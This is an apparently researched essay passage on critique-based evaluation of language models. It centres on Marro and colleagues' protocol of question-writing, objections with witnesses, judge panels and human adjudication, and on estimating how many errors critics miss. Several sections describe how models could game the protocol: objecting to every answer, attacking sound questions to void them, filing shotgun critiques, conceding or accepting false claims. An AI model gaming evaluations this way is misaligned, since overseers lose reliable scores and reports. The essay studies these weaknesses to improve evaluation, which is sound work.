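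Marro and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an evaluator can run stronger critics on old questions and update the ranking, while an ordinary benchmark needs new questions once models can answer the old ones. But surviving criticism is little evidence that an answer is correct if the search for flaws was weak, and in their trial only one model, the question's benchmarker, criticized each answer. If a critic finds a flaw 60% of the time, one critic misses it 40% of the time, and three independent critics all miss it 6.4% of the time. Real models miss some of the same flaws, so three of them would all miss it more often than that. Someone who has to rely on a particular answer should still use more than one critic.

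The definition doesn't specify how small a witness must be. Marro and colleagues suggest treating an answer as a network of n steps and requiring that the effort to confirm an error stay constant or grow only with the logarithm of n, as it did in the invoice search.

### Three kinds of claim

A critic can make three kinds of claim, and each needs its own kind of witness.

| Claim | What the critic alleges | Witness | Result if upheld |
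|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The answer contains a specific error | A counterexample, a violated condition, a failing test or a contradiction within the answer | The answerer loses |
| Ill-posedness | The question is incomplete, inconsistent or ambiguous in a way that changes the answer | Two incompatible readings, contradictory conditions or an undefined term that matters | The question is void |
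| Obscurity | Nobody can check the answer within the budget, because it omits or obscures key steps | The specific gaps | The answerer loses |

Suppose the question is "What is the smallest positive whole number n for which n² + n + 41 is not prime?" The right answer is 40. If a model answers 41, the critic can claim that the answer is incorrect and point out that n = 40 already gives 41 × 41.

If the benchmarker leaves out "positive whole number", the question is ill-posed, and the witness is a pair of conflicting readings. Someone who counts up from zero will still answer 40, but if n can be negative, there is no smallest n, because −41, −82, −123 and so on all give multiples of 41 that aren't prime.

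A model might also answer just "40". The critic can then claim obscurity, because the answer doesn't show that the 39 smaller numbers all give primes. An adjudicator with a computer can check them in a second and will reject the claim, but one with a pencil and ten minutes may have to uphold it, and the answerer then loses even though its answer is right.

Unverifiable answers lose because a critic can't give a counterexample to a step that isn't there. If they won, a model that couldn't solve a problem would do best to write "clearly" at the point where its argument fails. The answerer decides how much to explain, so it is reasonable to hold it responsible for making its answer checkable. The drawback is that the score partly measures how well a model explains itself. An upheld obscurity claim isn't evidence that the answer is false, so the formal definition of a critique-resilient answer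 mentions only incorrectness and ill-posedness. An obscure answer can therefore satisfy the definition and still lose its episode.

### Getting a question accepted

The benchmarker receives a topic, such as number theory, and writes a question with a full solution. If it didn't have to provide a solution, it could defeat every answerer by posing an unsolved conjecture. The benchmarker first checks its solution and can revise it. Other models then attack both the solution and the question. If an objection to either is upheld in adjudication, the question is void. Marro and colleagues call this step feasibility gating, and they gave each benchmarker up to five attempts to produce a question that passed.

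When a question is voided, every model's result on it is voided too, including those of models that didn't object, so no model loses points on a question that another model later shows to be faulty. But a void question is better for an answerer than a loss, so an answerer that is stuck can gain by attacking the question. The main protection against such attacks is the requirement that they include a witness.

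Feasibility gating shows that the benchmarker has an answer, but not that anyone else could find it. A benchmarker could multiply two secret 300-digit primes and ask for the factors. Anyone could check its solution by multiplying, but no answerer would have a realistic chance of finding it. Although the benchmarker is told to write a "challenging but solvable" problem, this question could survive every attack on its correctness. It would raise the benchmarker's score but barely affect the ranking of answerers, because they would all fail.

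Faulty questions also don't lower the benchmarker's score, because the ranking leaves them out. A model could fail on 43 of 44 topics and earn its whole benchmarking score from the one question that passed. The score is therefore best read alongside the number of the model's questions that passed.

### Answering and objecting

The answerer now either submits a solution or admits failure. Admitting failure counts as a loss, because otherwise a model could protect its score by declining every hard question.

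The benchmarker reads the solution and calls it correct, incorrect, insufficient (partly right, but with something important missing) or obscure. If it says "correct", the answerer wins immediately. For any other verdict, the benchmarker must give reasons, which it reviews and can revise before the other models see them. GPT-4 did poorly at checking its own puzzle solutions, so this review may not help much. But it takes little compute, may remove some mistaken objections, and doesn't decide the episode.

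One upheld material error is enough for the benchmarker to win, so it could try to win by raising many weak objections. If each has a 5% chance of being mistakenly upheld, twenty independent objections have a 64% chance of at least one being upheld. To discourage such "shotgun" critiques, the protocol allows the adjudicator to reject a critique for making too many claims. Marro and colleagues saw no critique in their trial that warranted rejection for this reason.

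The protocol has no safeguard against a related abuse, which is objecting to every answer. The benchmarker loses the episode if it accepts the answer or if the panel rejects its objection. Objecting is therefore never worse than accepting, and a benchmarker that only tried to maximize its score would always object. The models in the trial accepted about two-thirds of the answers, presumably because they were instructed to assess them honestly and had not been trained to win. It would help to penalize rejected critiques. If a rejected critique lost as many points as an upheld one gained, objecting would raise the benchmarker's expected score only when it was more likely than not to be right.

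### Debate, panel and person

If the benchmarker objects, the two models can debate the objection for up to five turns each, and either can concede early. The debate lets the answerer expose an objection that sounds plausible but is false. If the answerer instead corrects an error or supplies a missing justification, the judges must treat this as confirming the objection. Otherwise, a model could submit a rough sketch and fill in only the gaps that the benchmarker noticed.

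Next, all the other models vote on the claim. The trial had eight models, so each panel had six. Leaving out the two parties prevents a model from voting for itself, but not from favouring a related model, so GPT-4o could still judge a claim about GPT-5.2's answer. The judges are told to ignore any hints about who the parties are.

Each judge chooses one of six verdicts on a claim about an answer:

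| Verdict | Effect |
|---|---|
| The critic has found a substantive flaw | Upheld |
| Some of the critic's points are right and others are wrong | Upheld |
| The alleged error isn't an error | Rejected |
| The critic is right, but only about something trivial, such as inconsistent notation | Rejected |
| The answer is flawed, but not in the way the critic says | Rejected |
| The judge can't tell | Unresolved |

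Under the fifth verdict, the ranking can record a win for an answer that a judge knows to be wrong. Marro and colleagues give the example of a critic that calls a proof circular when its real fault is a missing case. The answerer still wins, even though the judge knows that the proof is incomplete. The rule makes sense because a critic could otherwise make a vague complaint about any weak model's answer and leave the judges to find the error, which would have them reading whole answers again.

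The panel's decision stands only if all the judges choose the same verdict. In the trial, if five judges reject a claim as false and one rejects it as trivial, that counts as a split. After a split, a person reviews the claim, the witness and the debate and rules on the dispute. She can use any tool, including a language model. If she isn't confident, a second person reviews her ruling, and a third settles any disagreement. If people can't resolve the claim, the protocol drops the episode.

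Requiring unanimity prevents a majority of judges with the same blind spot from outvoting the one that noticed the problem. It doesn't help if all of them have the blind spot, as Kohli's nine judges sometimes did. If evaluators have some human time available, people could check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

### One episode from start to finish

Marro and colleagues reproduce an episode about a compact self-adjoint operator. This is roughly an infinite table of numbers that stretches space along perpendicular directions. The amounts of stretching, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are its eigenvalues. The question had three parts:

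1. Prove that the eigenvalues approach zero.
2. Say when the sum of their squares is finite.
3. Explain why it matters whether that sum is finite.

The answerer dealt with the first two parts correctly. It said that the sum is finite exactly when the operator belongs to a class called Hilbert–Schmidt. In the third part, it said that these operators have a well-defined "trace norm", a measure of an operator's size, and gave the formula for a different measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. The two are

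$$\|T\|_{\text{HS}}=\Big(\sum_n|\lambda_n|^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \|T\|_{\text{trace}}=\sum_n|\lambda_n|$$

The answer's claim that Hilbert–Schmidt operators have a finite trace norm is a mathematical error, not just a slip in naming. If an operator's eigenvalues are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, its Hilbert–Schmidt norm is about 1.28, but its trace norm is infinite because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit.

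The benchmarker accepted the first two parts and objected to the third, giving the correct definitions of both norms. It also objected to a statement that Hilbert–Schmidt operators are integral operators, which work by integrating a function against a fixed formula. As the benchmarker pointed out, this is true in certain spaces of functions but not literally true in every space the question covers. The second objection is weaker, because mathematicians can always translate such a space into one where the statement holds. On its own, it might have divided the panel over whether it was substantive or trivial.

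The answerer conceded both points in the debate, which under the rules confirmed the critique. Five of the six judges ruled for the benchmarker with a confidence of 5 out of 5. The sixth, GPT-3.5, voted that the critique was wrong, with a confidence of 4. Yet the reason it gave was that the answerer had admitted the errors, which showed that the critique was valid. The name of the option it chose, "defender_wins_incorrect", may have contributed to this contradiction, since "incorrect" could seem to describe the answer instead of the critique.

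The protocol is based only on the judges' votes, not their explanations, so this counted as a split panel and went to a person. She could skip the proof in the first part and only had to compare one formula with a textbook definition. A majority vote would have made her check unnecessary here, but the same rule would also overrule a lone judge with a good reason to dissent.

If she upholds the critique, the answerer loses the whole episode despite getting two of the three parts right. A judge who scored the answer as a whole might have given it a good mark. The stricter rule usually suits proofs, because one false step can invalidate everything after it. It suits this answer less well, since nothing else depended on the closing explanation that contained the error.

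### From wins to scores

To turn wins and losses into a ranking, Marro and colleagues adapt the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of paired contests. Chess ratings work in a similar way. In this case, each contest is between an answerer and a question:

$$\Pr(\text{answerer wins})=\sigma(\beta-\alpha-\delta),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here β is the answerer's strength, α is the benchmarker's strength, and δ is how much harder the question is than the benchmarker's other questions. The sum α + δ is the question's difficulty, which the model estimates from the results, so nobody has to label questions as easy or hard.

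Suppose an answerer with β = 1.5 meets a benchmarker with α = 0.5. On a typical question from that benchmarker (δ = 0), the answerer's chance of winning is σ(1), or 73%. On a harder question (δ = 1), it is σ(0), or 50%. On an easier one (δ = −1), it is σ(2), or 88%. Each additional point of difficulty divides the odds of winning by e, about 2.7.

The calculation also works in reverse, from win rate to α. If this answerer wins 90% of its episodes against one benchmarker, its odds are nine to one. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2, so that benchmarker's α is about 1.5 − 2.2 = −0.7. If the answerer wins only half its episodes against another benchmarker, that benchmarker's α is 1.5. In practice, a computer estimates the strengths of all the models and the difficulties of all the questions together.

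Adding 10 to every α and every β would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Marro and colleagues set the average β to zero. The best-fitting β for a model that wins every episode would be infinite, so they also start by assuming that each score comes from a bell curve centred on zero, which pulls extreme estimates towards zero.

The widths of the curves for α and β come from the data, but Marro and colleagues arbitrarily set the standard deviation of δ to 1. This assumes that about 95% of a benchmarker's questions are within two points of their average difficulty. If a model writes mostly easy questions and a few extremely hard ones, the fit will tend to underestimate how hard those few are.

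For presentation, they convert the scores to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. On the usual version of this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the one-point lead in the first example becomes 174 points. To estimate the uncertainty, they recalculate the ranking many times on random resamples of the questions. They keep all the results for each question together when resampling, because one strange question can affect every model that answers it.

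### Why question-writing and error-finding share a score

α is a single score for the benchmarker's two jobs, writing questions and finding errors. Marro and colleagues considered scoring them separately but abandoned the idea because the results can't distinguish the two abilities. When an answer survives, either the question was easy, which should lower the model's score for question-writing, or the critic missed an error, which should lower its score for criticism, even though the question may have been excellent.

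Two benchmarkers can have the same record of wins and losses even if one writes easy questions and catches every error, while the other writes hard questions and misses most errors. Suppose that 80% of the answers to each benchmarker's questions survive. In the first case, 80% of the answers are right and the benchmarker catches all the wrong ones. In the second, only 50% are right and the benchmarker catches 40% of the errors, so another 30% of the answers survive despite being wrong.

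Having several models criticize the same answers would help compare the critics. If one finds a valid error where another finds nothing, it did better on that answer. But the comparison wouldn't reveal errors that all the critics miss, so nobody could tell from the results how good even the best critic is.

Combining the two jobs does less damage to the answerers' scores than one might expect. If a benchmarker misses many errors, answerers usually beat it, its α falls, and a win against it adds little to an answerer's score. This correction works if the benchmarker is equally lenient towards all answerers. If it catches crude errors from weak models but misses subtle ones from strong models, the strong models' scores will be too high.

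The benchmarking score, α, is harder to interpret. Marro and colleagues say that it is meaningful only within the protocol and that a model that poses harder questions isn't necessarily better in any broader sense. A high α may come entirely from hard questions, so someone choosing a critic can't rely on it.

### Schemes that judge whole answers

In 1535, the mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each set 30 problems for the other. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of his. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied this format to 19 language models, each of which wrote 30 problems and tried to solve those written by the others. Its scoring formula is nearly the same as Marro and colleagues', but it rates problem-writing separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first at writing problems and GPT-5.4 at solving them.

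They can separate the two because the authors don't have to find any errors. Every problem has a single expression as its answer, and software compares each solver's answer with the author's. If any solver disagrees with the author, a single verifier model decides whether the problem is valid and which answer is right. Authors get no credit for invalid problems. If an author's own answer is wrong, its credit for that problem can't exceed the average difficulty of the problems it answered correctly. This discourages authors from posing hard problems they can't solve.

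The verifier is itself a judge, so its verdicts need checking too. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.4, which was also the top-ranked solver, and then repeated the verification of 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time, and on the right answer to the remaining problems 99.4% of the time. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5.4 ranked first because it favoured itself, but it doesn't rule out errors that both models share. The verifier also never sees a problem if every solver repeats the author's mistake.

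Other schemes use opposing models to grade answers to open-ended questions. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026), advocates argue for each of two answers, a judge scores their arguments against a rubric, and jurors vote for the better answer. The jurors play characters, such as a retired ethics professor or a social worker. On the conversational questions in MT-Bench, the slower of D3's two versions agreed with human judgments 86.3% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a single judge. Harrasse and colleagues found that much of the improvement came from using five jurors instead of one, even though all the jurors used the same underlying model.

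Some schemes include a dedicated critic. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes DEBATE, which adds a devil's advocate to challenge the evaluation, and another scheme with a grader, a prosecutor and a defence attorney. These critics may well improve a judge's decision, but their objections only contribute to an overall assessment, whereas in the protocol of Marro and colleagues the adjudicator rules only on the objection.

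The difference matters most when both answers are wrong. The jurors in D3 still have to choose the better one, and their vote doesn't show that it is wrong. They also have to weigh all the arguments about both answers, so they have at least as much to assess as a single judge would. This may be the best available approach for essays or advice, because a reader can prefer one answer without being able to refute the other. Giving the jurors personas raised their agreement with people by 5.7 percentage points on subjective tasks such as writing and ethics, but by only 0.5 points on coding, mathematics and factual questions.

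## What the mathematics trial showed, and the errors no critic reported

Marro and colleagues tried their protocol on mathematics with eight models. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale were among the strongest available in late 2025. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Llama 4 Maverick were older or weaker. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven models answered it. This produced 352 questions and 2,464 question–answer pairs. The model calls cost about $3,300. People with master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science spent about 90 hours ruling on claims.

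All 176 questions from the four stronger models passed feasibility gating, but only 8 of GPT-3.5's 44 did. In total 271 questions passed, and each went to seven answerers, giving the 1,897 episodes that count towards the ranking.

### What the scores predict

Marro and colleagues compared their ranking of models as answerers with the same models' results in three mathematics contests written by people. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.85 for AIME 2025, 0.83 for BRUMO 2025 and 0.82 for HMMT February 2025.

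These figures are less impressive than they look because the eight models fall into two widely separated groups. The stronger four scored above 81% in every contest and the weaker four below 28%. A ranking that put the right four models on top but ordered each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. The published figures come from resampled rankings, which adds some noise, so the full ranking may fit the contests a little better.

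The scores also predicted new results. Marro and colleagues repeatedly fitted them to four-fifths of the data and predicted the rest, and 92.2% of the predictions were right. Always guessing that the answerer wins would have been right 64.6% of the time. But the published win rates show that a much cruder rule does almost as well:

| Question written by | Answered by | Episodes | Answerer won |
|---|---|---|---|
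| Stronger four | Stronger four | 528 | 96% |
| Stronger four | Weaker four | 704 | 14% |
| Weaker four | Any model | 665 | 93% |

Predicting a loss whenever a weaker model answers a stronger model's question, and a win otherwise, is right in 1,736 of the 1,897 episodes, or 91.5%. The fitted scores do give better probabilities, with a mean squared error of 0.061, compared with 0.076 for the three averages in the table and 0.229 for the base rate.

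The trial gives much less evidence about which of the best models is best. The four stronger models lost only 19 of the 528 episodes in which they answered one another's questions, and 15 of those losses were on questions by GPT-5.2, which never had to answer its own questions. They never lost on the weaker models' questions. The protocol can clearly tell a 2025 model from a 2022 one, but any school mathematics test can do that too. The protocol is meant to compare models at the frontier, and the trial produced only 19 losses on which to base that comparison.

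### Who decided each episode

People are supposed to be the final adjudicators, but they decided only about 2% of the scored episodes.

| What happened | Who decided | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| The question's author accepted the answer | One model | 1,201 |
| All the judges upheld the author's objection | Six models | 566 |
| The answerer admitted failure | The answerer | 78 |
| The judges split | A person | 42 |
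| All the judges rejected the objection | Six models | 10 |

(Marro and colleagues report that 44 of these claims went to people, but that would make 620 rulings on 618 objections. Their totals for wins and losses imply 42, of which people upheld 27 and rejected 15.)

The largest row is the most worrying, because for 1,201 of the 1,819 submitted answers, the only check was that the model that wrote the question called the answer correct. The regress therefore returned for about two-thirds of the answers, since each relied on a single model's verdict on a whole answer, as the mathematician did when she asked a second model about her 50-page proof. Unlike an ordinary judge, the question's author has its own solution, which the other models have already attacked. That helps a lot if the question has a single numerical answer, but less if the answer is a proof that takes a different route.

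GPT-3.5's results may depend heavily on the critic. It lost all 176 episodes in which a stronger model wrote the question and looked for errors, but it won 54 of 87 when a weaker model did. Weaker models write easier questions, which must explain part of the difference. They may also have missed errors that GPT-5.2 would have caught.

The regress was shorter in the 576 disputes that the panel settled, because each judge ruled on a localized claim and a person could have checked any of the rulings in reasonable time. But the rules didn't require a person to check them. Six models that share blind spots also supply fewer than six independent votes. The judges read the same debate, under an instruction that a concession confirms the objection. If an answerer conceded a false objection, all six had the same bad reason to uphold it. Models do go along with false claims. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren,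 2026) cites a test in which the best model "proved" false theorems about 29% of the time instead of pointing out that they were false.

A person decided the 42 split cases, which mostly ended the regress there. If she consults a language model, she is still the final check as long as she checks the line it points to; if she accepts the model's output without checking, she has only added another judge. People ruled on 186 claims, counting preliminary experiments and disputes about questions. If the 90 hours cover all of them, each ruling took about half an hour, so ruling on a localized claim is quick only compared with reading the whole answer.

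Three of the later analyses used GPT-5.4, which is stronger than all eight models, instead of a human adjudicator. In one, it rated the answers and critiques as a stand-in for ground truth. In another, it looked for contradictions between surviving answers. In the third, it was the only evaluator in a test of whether different prompts change the ranking (they mostly didn't). Using a stronger model is sensible if people are short of time, but nobody measured GPT-5.4's error rates on this task, so its verdicts are open to the same doubt as any other judge's.

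### Could GPT-3.5 replace the people?

On their project page, Marro and colleagues argue that if a model as weak as GPT-3.5 can rank GPT-5.2 correctly, mathematicians will be able to rank the next generation of models. Their evidence is that the rankings barely change when a weak model replaces people as the adjudicator, with a rank correlation that is always at least 0.98.

Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight models lowers the correlation to 0.976, so no replacement moved more than one neighbouring pair. The order of the answerers stayed the same when GPT-3.5, GPT-5.2 or Claude 4.5 Opus adjudicated, and one pair changed places when any of the other five did, including Gemini 3 Pro. The adjudicator probably had very little influence on the ranking, since GPT-3.5 is unlikely to be a better adjudicator than Gemini 3 Pro.

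The panel alone upheld 566 of the 618 objections (about 92%), and human rulings brought the total to 593 (96%). An adjudicator that upheld every objection without reading anything would therefore agree with the final verdict 96% of the time and change only 25 of the 1,897 results. The ranking could easily stay the same after so few changes, so although GPT-3.5 may be a good adjudicator, this test couldn't have shown that it was a bad one.

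Agreement with people's rulings is a harder test, because people mostly saw the claims on which the judges had split. On the 42 split objections to answers, an adjudicator that always upheld the objection would agree with people only 64% of the time. But with so few cases, an adjudicator's measured agreement could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low. Including every claim that people ruled on, in the preliminary experiments and the main trial, would raise the number of cases to only 186.

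Marro and colleagues also report how often GPT-5.4 agreed with each model's verdicts on critiques. Agreement ranged from 88% to 96%. GPT-3.5 had the second-highest rate, 95.3%, although GPT-5.4 considered only 15.7% of GPT-3.5's answers correct. The researchers conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them.

That doesn't follow, and the reason is in another column of the same table. It gives each model's F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the errors it alleges are real) with recall (how many of the real errors it alleges). If a model and GPT-5.4 never agree that an item is free of error, and their agreement rate is a, then

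$$F_1=\frac{2a}{1+a}$$

For GPT-3.5, a = 0.953 gives 0.976, the published score. For the other seven models, the formula also matches the published scores to within about 0.001. So the items behind these rates include hardly any on which both models found nothing wrong. If the comparison had covered accepted answers as well as disputed ones, there would have been hundreds of such items.

The rates seem to show that when a model objects to an answer, the objection is usually valid, but they don't measure how many errors the model misses. A critic that reported only the most obvious tenth of the errors would still get an excellent score.

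A better test would use equal numbers of valid and invalid objections, so that an adjudicator that upheld every objection would score 50%. Only 25 objections to answers were rejected in the trial, which is too few for such a test. If an adjudicator correctly rejected 20 of those 25, its true rate of correct rejections could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 91%.

### What a critic's silence proves

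How much an answer's survival is worth depends on how often critics fail to notice an error. Let θ be the share of answers that are right before anyone criticizes them, and let m be the miss rate, the share of wrong answers that survive. If right answers always survive, then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{survived})=\frac{\theta}{\theta+m\,(1-\theta)}$$

Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right. If critics miss 10% of the wrong ones, 30 wrong answers survive alongside the 700 right ones, so a surviving answer is right 96% of the time. If critics miss half, 150 wrong answers survive, and a surviving answer is right 82% of the time. Survival multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1/m, where m is the share of wrong answers critics miss, just as a judge's acceptance multiplies them by s/α. A critic has an advantage over a judge only when it objects, because the objection gives the reader something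 to check.

The starting rate matters just as much:

| Right before criticism | Critics miss 10% | Critics miss 50% | Critics miss 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 95% | 91% |
| 70% | 96% | 82% | 72% |
| 20% | 71% | 33% | 22% |

The bottom row is the most worrying for open problems. Models often get these problems wrong, and the errors that remain are probably harder to find, so both numbers get worse.

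The record of wins and losses isn't enough to calculate the miss rate. In the trial, adjudicators upheld 593 objections and 1,226 answers survived. If the upheld objections were all valid and accounted for 90% of the wrong answers, 66 wrong answers survived, about 5% of the survivors. If they accounted for half, 593 wrong answers survived, or 48%. The second possibility is hard to believe, since 889 of the surviving answers came from the four stronger models, which do very well in contests. But that argument relies on the contests' answer keys, which won't be available for harder questions.

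It is tempting to compare two sets of critics by how many errors remain after they have finished. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives an identity that shows when this goes wrong. If a share π of the answers is wrong, and reviewers pick out a share b of all answers and thereby catch a share R of the errors, the error rate among the rest is

$$\frac{\pi\,(1-R)}{1-b}$$

Comparing two groups of critics by the error rate among the answers they accept is fair only if both groups examine the same answers. If neither group raises false alarms, critics that miss half of the errors in an easy set, where 5% of answers are wrong, leave an error rate of 2.6%. Critics that miss only 10% of the errors in a set where 30% of answers are wrong leave 4.1%, so the worse critics appear to have done better.

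Koren had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results in economic theory while OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them. The pair caught three of its own false claims, including one that a single confident pass would probably have missed. Koren still labels the remaining mathematics as unverified, which seems right, because one can't infer from three caught errors how many there were. Koren also writes that a model checking its own work "cannot flag an error it does not perceive", and the same applies to a second model with the same blind spot.

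### Planting known errors

While people can still read whole answers, the simplest way to estimate the miss rate is to have them read a random sample of the accepted ones. If experts read 100 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of accepted answers contain errors they would find. The trial's adjudicators could often follow the mathematics, so experts could probably have checked at least some of the 1,201 accepted answers this way. Evaluators need less direct methods for answers that people can't read in full.

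One way to measure what critics miss is to plant errors and count how many they find. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions suitable for this in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. Some are correct and some are flawed, and experts or the solutions' own writers have noted what is wrong. The paper tested whether models could tell if a solution was flawed and whether they could identify the flaw.

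A critic has to name the actual error in a flawed solution, because an objection that names the wrong problem fails under the protocol. Some models were much better at telling correct solutions from flawed ones than at naming the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at the first task but clearly worse at the second.

| Material | Flaws identified by the best model | Comparison |
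|---|---|---|
| University-level mathematics and science (TheoremQA) | 87% | 91% (o3 given the correct solution too) |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 69% | 79% (o3 given the correct solution too) |
| Medical questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Arguments about code that reach the right verdict for faulty reasons | 40% | 26% (programmers) |

If 70% of answers were right before checking, a miss rate of 13% (first row) would make a surviving answer right 95% of the time, and a miss rate of 31% (second row) would make it right 88% of the time. These miss rates may be slightly too high. Even when given the correct solution, o3 disagreed with the solutions' authors about the first error in 9% and 21% of cases, which suggests that it isn't always clear which error comes first. The best models in this test also date from 2025, and newer ones presumably do better.

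The last row is more troubling. It covers arguments with the correct verdict on whether a program works but the wrong reasons for it. A reader who knows the right verdict sees nothing suspicious, and both models and people missed most of the faults. Critics face the same difficulty with a bad proof of a true theorem.

A language model also decided whether each description of an error matched the annotated one. This model was technically another judge, but comparing a description with a reference is a much narrower task than deciding whether a solution is correct.

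Planted errors can be too easy to find. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, a 2026 audit of model reviewers, for example, changed a speed-up in a paper's abstract from 2.25 times to 2.5 times but left the original figure in the results section. Another altered sentence said that the researchers trained and tested on the same data, though the description of the set-up showed otherwise. A critic can find such errors by noticing that two passages disagree. When an author makes an honest mistake in step 3, steps 4 to 40 usually build on it, and no passage contradicts it.

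Even so, planted errors can be hard to find. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) inserted errors into research papers and ran several AI reviewers on them. OpenAIReview found 47% of the errors in mathematical notation, hardly more than the 46% found by a model with a single prompt. Another system, Reviewer3, found 10% of the errors in reasoning. Two of the systems list only the five to ten most important problems in each paper, so they may have detected errors they didn't report, which a critique protocol would still count as misses.

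Planted errors should therefore resemble the mistakes that the answerers actually make. The best source is errors that critics missed and someone later found. The test set should also include correct answers, since a critic that objects to everything will find every planted error.

### Contradictions between surviving answers

If two answers to the same question survive criticism but contradict each other, at least one is wrong and its critic missed the error. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 3,779 pairs of answers that nobody had proved wrong, and it found contradictions in 160, or 4.2%.

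Most of the contradictions involved the weaker models. GPT-3.5 had 62 surviving answers, including its solutions to its own accepted questions, and nine of them contradicted GPT-5.2's. Among the four stronger models, only 3 of 1,570 pairs of answers contradicted each other. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors go undetected as models improve.

That may well be true, but strong models could also be making the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, more accurate models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Two identical wrong answers don't contradict each other, and two faulty proofs of the same theorem need not either. Many of the trial's questions may have asked for a proof, as the one about eigenvalues did, and answers to those can contradict each other only if they make incompatible claims along the way.

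The contradictions therefore give a lower limit on the error rate, as the consistency floor does for judges. GPT-3.5's results suggest how far the true rate can exceed that limit. If GPT-5.2 was right in all nine cases, at least 15% of GPT-3.5's surviving answers were wrong. But GPT-3.5 won 20.5% of its episodes, while GPT-5.4 rated only 15.7% of GPT-3.5's answers correct. If both figures cover the same questions and GPT-5.4's ratings are accurate, at least 23% of GPT-3.5's winning answers were wrong.

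### Rerunning with stronger critics

A stronger critic can recheck answers that weaker ones let through. Suppose one checks 200 answers chosen at random from the 1,226 that survived the trial, and adjudicators uphold new objections to eight. That is 4%, which would mean about 49 wrong answers among the 1,226. With the 593 already found, the total would be about 642, and the original critics would have missed about 8% of them. This is again a lower limit, because the new critic misses errors too.

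Marro and colleagues already had a suitable critic in GPT-5.4, but its rating is just another verdict on a whole answer. It would be more useful to ask it for a witness against every surviving answer it considers wrong, and to have people judge each witness. At half an hour each, judging 50 witnesses would take 25 hours.

Errors in ordinary benchmarks can go unnoticed for a long time until someone checks closely enough. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that later audits of two widely used benchmarks, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, led to corrected versions called MMLU-Redux and HLE-Verified. Koren notes that a substantial fraction of the original FrontierMath problems also contained errors, even though expert mathematicians had written the problems.

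### Counting the overlap between critics

The mathematician George Pólya suggested a neat way to estimate how many errors two proofreaders have both missed. As Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, explains, if one finds a errors, the other finds b, and c of these are the same, the total number is about

$$\frac{ab}{c}$$

Suppose one critic finds 40 errors in a set of answers and another finds 30, of which 20 are on both lists. The second critic found half of the errors that the first one found, so it probably finds about half of all errors. If its 30 errors are about half, the total is about 60. Together the critics found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain that neither found. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recatching animals. Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects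 remain after an inspection.

The calculation assumes that the critics find errors independently. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and two critics each independently find 80% of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. Each critic finds 40 errors, including 32 that both find. The formula gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50, which is the correct number of obvious errors but leaves out every subtle one. Adding more critics who miss the same errors would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 50.

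Language models probably have this problem. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared reviews of cancer research and found that models tended to name the same limitations as one another, while experts named complementary ones. An estimate from two model critics should therefore usually be treated as a minimum.

False objections and specialization among critics also push the estimate up. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) works out a simple case of false objections in which one critic's list is complete and correct. If there are 60 real errors and the second critic makes 40 claims, of which 30 are right, the formula gives 60 × 40 / 30 = 80. Adjudicators should therefore rule on the claims before anyone counts them. If one critic checks only algebra and the other only definitions, their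 lists barely overlap, and the formula will suggest a huge number of missed errors even if together they have found them all.

Pairing a person with a model reduces shared blind spots but may cause this opposite problem. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found that human and AI reviewers mostly flagged different paragraphs of the same papers. Someone with both kinds of critic could compare the estimate from two models with the estimate from a model and a person. If the second estimate is much larger, she should suspect that the models share a blind spot, though she would need to look at the errors to rule out specialization.

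The trial's scored answers can't be used for such an estimate, because each had only one critic. But during feasibility gating, seven models had the chance to attack each author's own solution. If the records list which model found which error, anyone could count the overlaps without running another model.

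## How well people and weaker models rule on a disputed claim

An adjudicator can reject a valid objection because she doesn't recognize the error, or uphold an objection to an error that the critic made up. The mathematics trial is weak evidence of how often either happens, because adjudicators upheld almost every objection. Debate experiments in which the researchers knew the right answers in advance provide better evidence.

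### The early experiments and their hidden texts

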